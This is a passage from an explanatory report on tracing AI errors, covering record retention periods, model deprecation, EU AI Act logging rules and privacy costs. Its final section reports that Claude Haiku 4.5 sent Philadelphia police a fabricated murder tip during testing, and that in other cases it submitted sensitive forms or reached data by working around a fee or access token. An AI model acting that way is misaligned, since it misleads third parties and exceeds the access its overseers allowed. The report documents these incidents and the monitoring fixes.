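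Another barrier is a lack of ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare with the AI's. Rao and colleagues cite research that found these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment. Participants added that some kinds of performance require long-term tracking. The report documents difficulties described by experts and in papers, but doesn't measure how often companies run into each one.

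For the pipe company, fragmented logs worsen the shortage of ground truth. A leak can supply the right answer for an old report, but only if staff can still match the two. If the company deletes the AI's answers after six months, it loses most of the ground truth that the leaks would have provided.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

Even with complete records, a company may not be able to rerun the model that produced an output. Many companies use AI models that run on the supplier's computers, and the supplier eventually retires those models. *Claude Haiku 3.5 Scheduled for Deprecation* (2025) warned users that any request to one version of that model would return an error after 19 February 2026. The version's name includes the date 22 October 2024, about 16 months earlier.

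Suppose the pipe company had used this version for the whole 16 months. With an average latency of three years, only about 19 percent of the missed defects would have leaked before the model became unavailable. For the other 81 percent, nobody could run the old report through the model again to see whether it repeated the error, add a measurement to a copy of the report to see whether the answer changed, or calculate how often the version missed defects of that kind.

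They could still search the stored answers and have an engineer or a newer model reread the old reports. This finds wrong decisions but doesn't explain them. If the newer model opens an order for the rusted pipe, that shows only that the two models differ.

Before the withdrawal, the company can run the old version several times on a large set of past reports, including altered copies, and save every answer. It could also choose a model that it can store and run itself, though it would have to keep the surrounding software as well. Even then, a rerun may produce a different answer from the original.

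### How long to keep the records

A record is useful for tracing only if it still exists when the harm appears. With an exponential latency averaging L years, the share of errors that surface within R years is 1 − e^(−R/L). To cover a chosen share, the company has to keep its records for

R = −L × ln(1 − share covered)

With L = 3 years, the company would need to keep records for −3 × ln(0.05), or about nine years, to cover 95 percent of errors, and for almost 14 years to cover 99 percent. Because its estimate of L may be badly wrong, the table also shows the results if errors take twice as long to surface.

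| Records kept for | Errors that surface in time, average latency 3 years | Average latency 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15% | 8% |
| 1 year | 28% | 15% |
| 3 years | 63% | 39% |
| 5 years | 81% | 57% |
| 9 years | 95% | 78% |

The company should add a few months for the investigation. Once staff suspect a systematic error, they should suspend automatic deletion of related records.

Keeping records for less time is less harmful when many outputs share one fault. If the AI misses ten defects at about the same time, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one leaks within six months. Staff who traced that leak could then save the records of the other nine. If staff trace only one leak in four, rather than every leak, the chance that they trace at least one in that time falls to 34 percent.

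### The European Union's minimum periods

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs that is much shorter than nine years. High-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by their use, must record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that supply or use such systems must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The pipe company's AI might qualify as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of gas or water.

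Keeping logs for six months covers 95 percent of errors only if they take two months to surface on average. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have missed a similar case. But six months is a minimum, and a company whose errors take years to surface could reasonably argue that an "appropriate" period also means years.

Article 18 requires the supplier to keep technical documentation for longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. This documentation describes the system's design and testing, but not how the AI handled the March report. After a late leak, the company could therefore have a complete description of the AI but no record of its decision. The ten years also start when the system launches, not when it produces the output. If the AI makes an error three years after launch, seven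 years remain, which is long enough for about 90 percent of such errors to surface.

These duties do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new date in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A company that waits for these dates to start logging will have no records for the errors that surface first.

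### Privacy and storage costs

Keeping records for a long time can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not allow organizations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purpose requires. The pipe company's records mainly identify its inspectors and engineers, but almost every input at a hospital or bank describes a patient or customer, so complying is harder there. In either case, a retention period based on how long harms take to surface is easier to justify than keeping everything in case it proves useful.

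Removing names from activity logs may not make them anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's activities could identify its user, even if the agent's identifier does not. They also cite legal limits on sharing logs that contain personal data without consent. These limits make it harder for an outside investigator to trace a failure through several companies.

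The company can keep different parts of the record for different periods. It needs a short entry for every output, with the report number, model version, decision and reviewer's code, because a recall has to reach every affected pipe. After a year, it could delete photographs that show people. It could also store the list of reviewers' names separately. Keeping full records for only a random tenth of the reports would help estimate error rates, but nine out of ten leaks would have no full record.

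Storage costs the pipe company little. If each report takes 5 megabytes with its attachments, nine years of reports come to 900 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, that is $216 a year, compared with $20,000 for one missed defect. Most of the company's expense would probably be for staff who keep the records searchable as its software changes. Storage costs may matter more for agents that record every step of long tasks. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said some organizations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and mentioned long agent tasks in particular.

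### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A recent case shows how much tracing a failure depends on the records of whoever ran the AI. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police false information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send tips.

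Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model said it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator. The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

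Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), which says an internal review uncovered the incidents in Anthropic's report. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) also gives 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October, the day Anthropic and the police met. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to alert the police, so faster notification alone would have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

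The police had little chance of discovering the error themselves. The tip had gone to spam and never reached the center that vets such information. This protected the investigation, but it also meant that no detective saw the tip and tried to find out who had sent it. A detective who tried would have had little information to work with, because the model had left the name and contact fields empty. The police found the tip in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it.

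An automated test could make this easier by putting the company's name and a run number in every message it sends. However, Rao and colleagues say that identifiers for AI agents are neither standardized nor mature. It would be better still if such a test could not submit real forms.

Anthropic shut down the testing process, added a validation step for future tests, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Bot Mutiny adds that the company built tools that blocked all the cases in its report when it tested them, though this doesn't establish how well the tools will catch new cases. Anthropic is also modifying its training to make such behavior less likely.

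When models had already sent messages, Anthropic had to search its records and contact the organizations involved. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts the cases into four categories, including sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted and data that it reached by working around a fee or an access token. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites, and Anthropic says it notified each agency. It describes the impact of the cases identified "to date" as minimal. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification.
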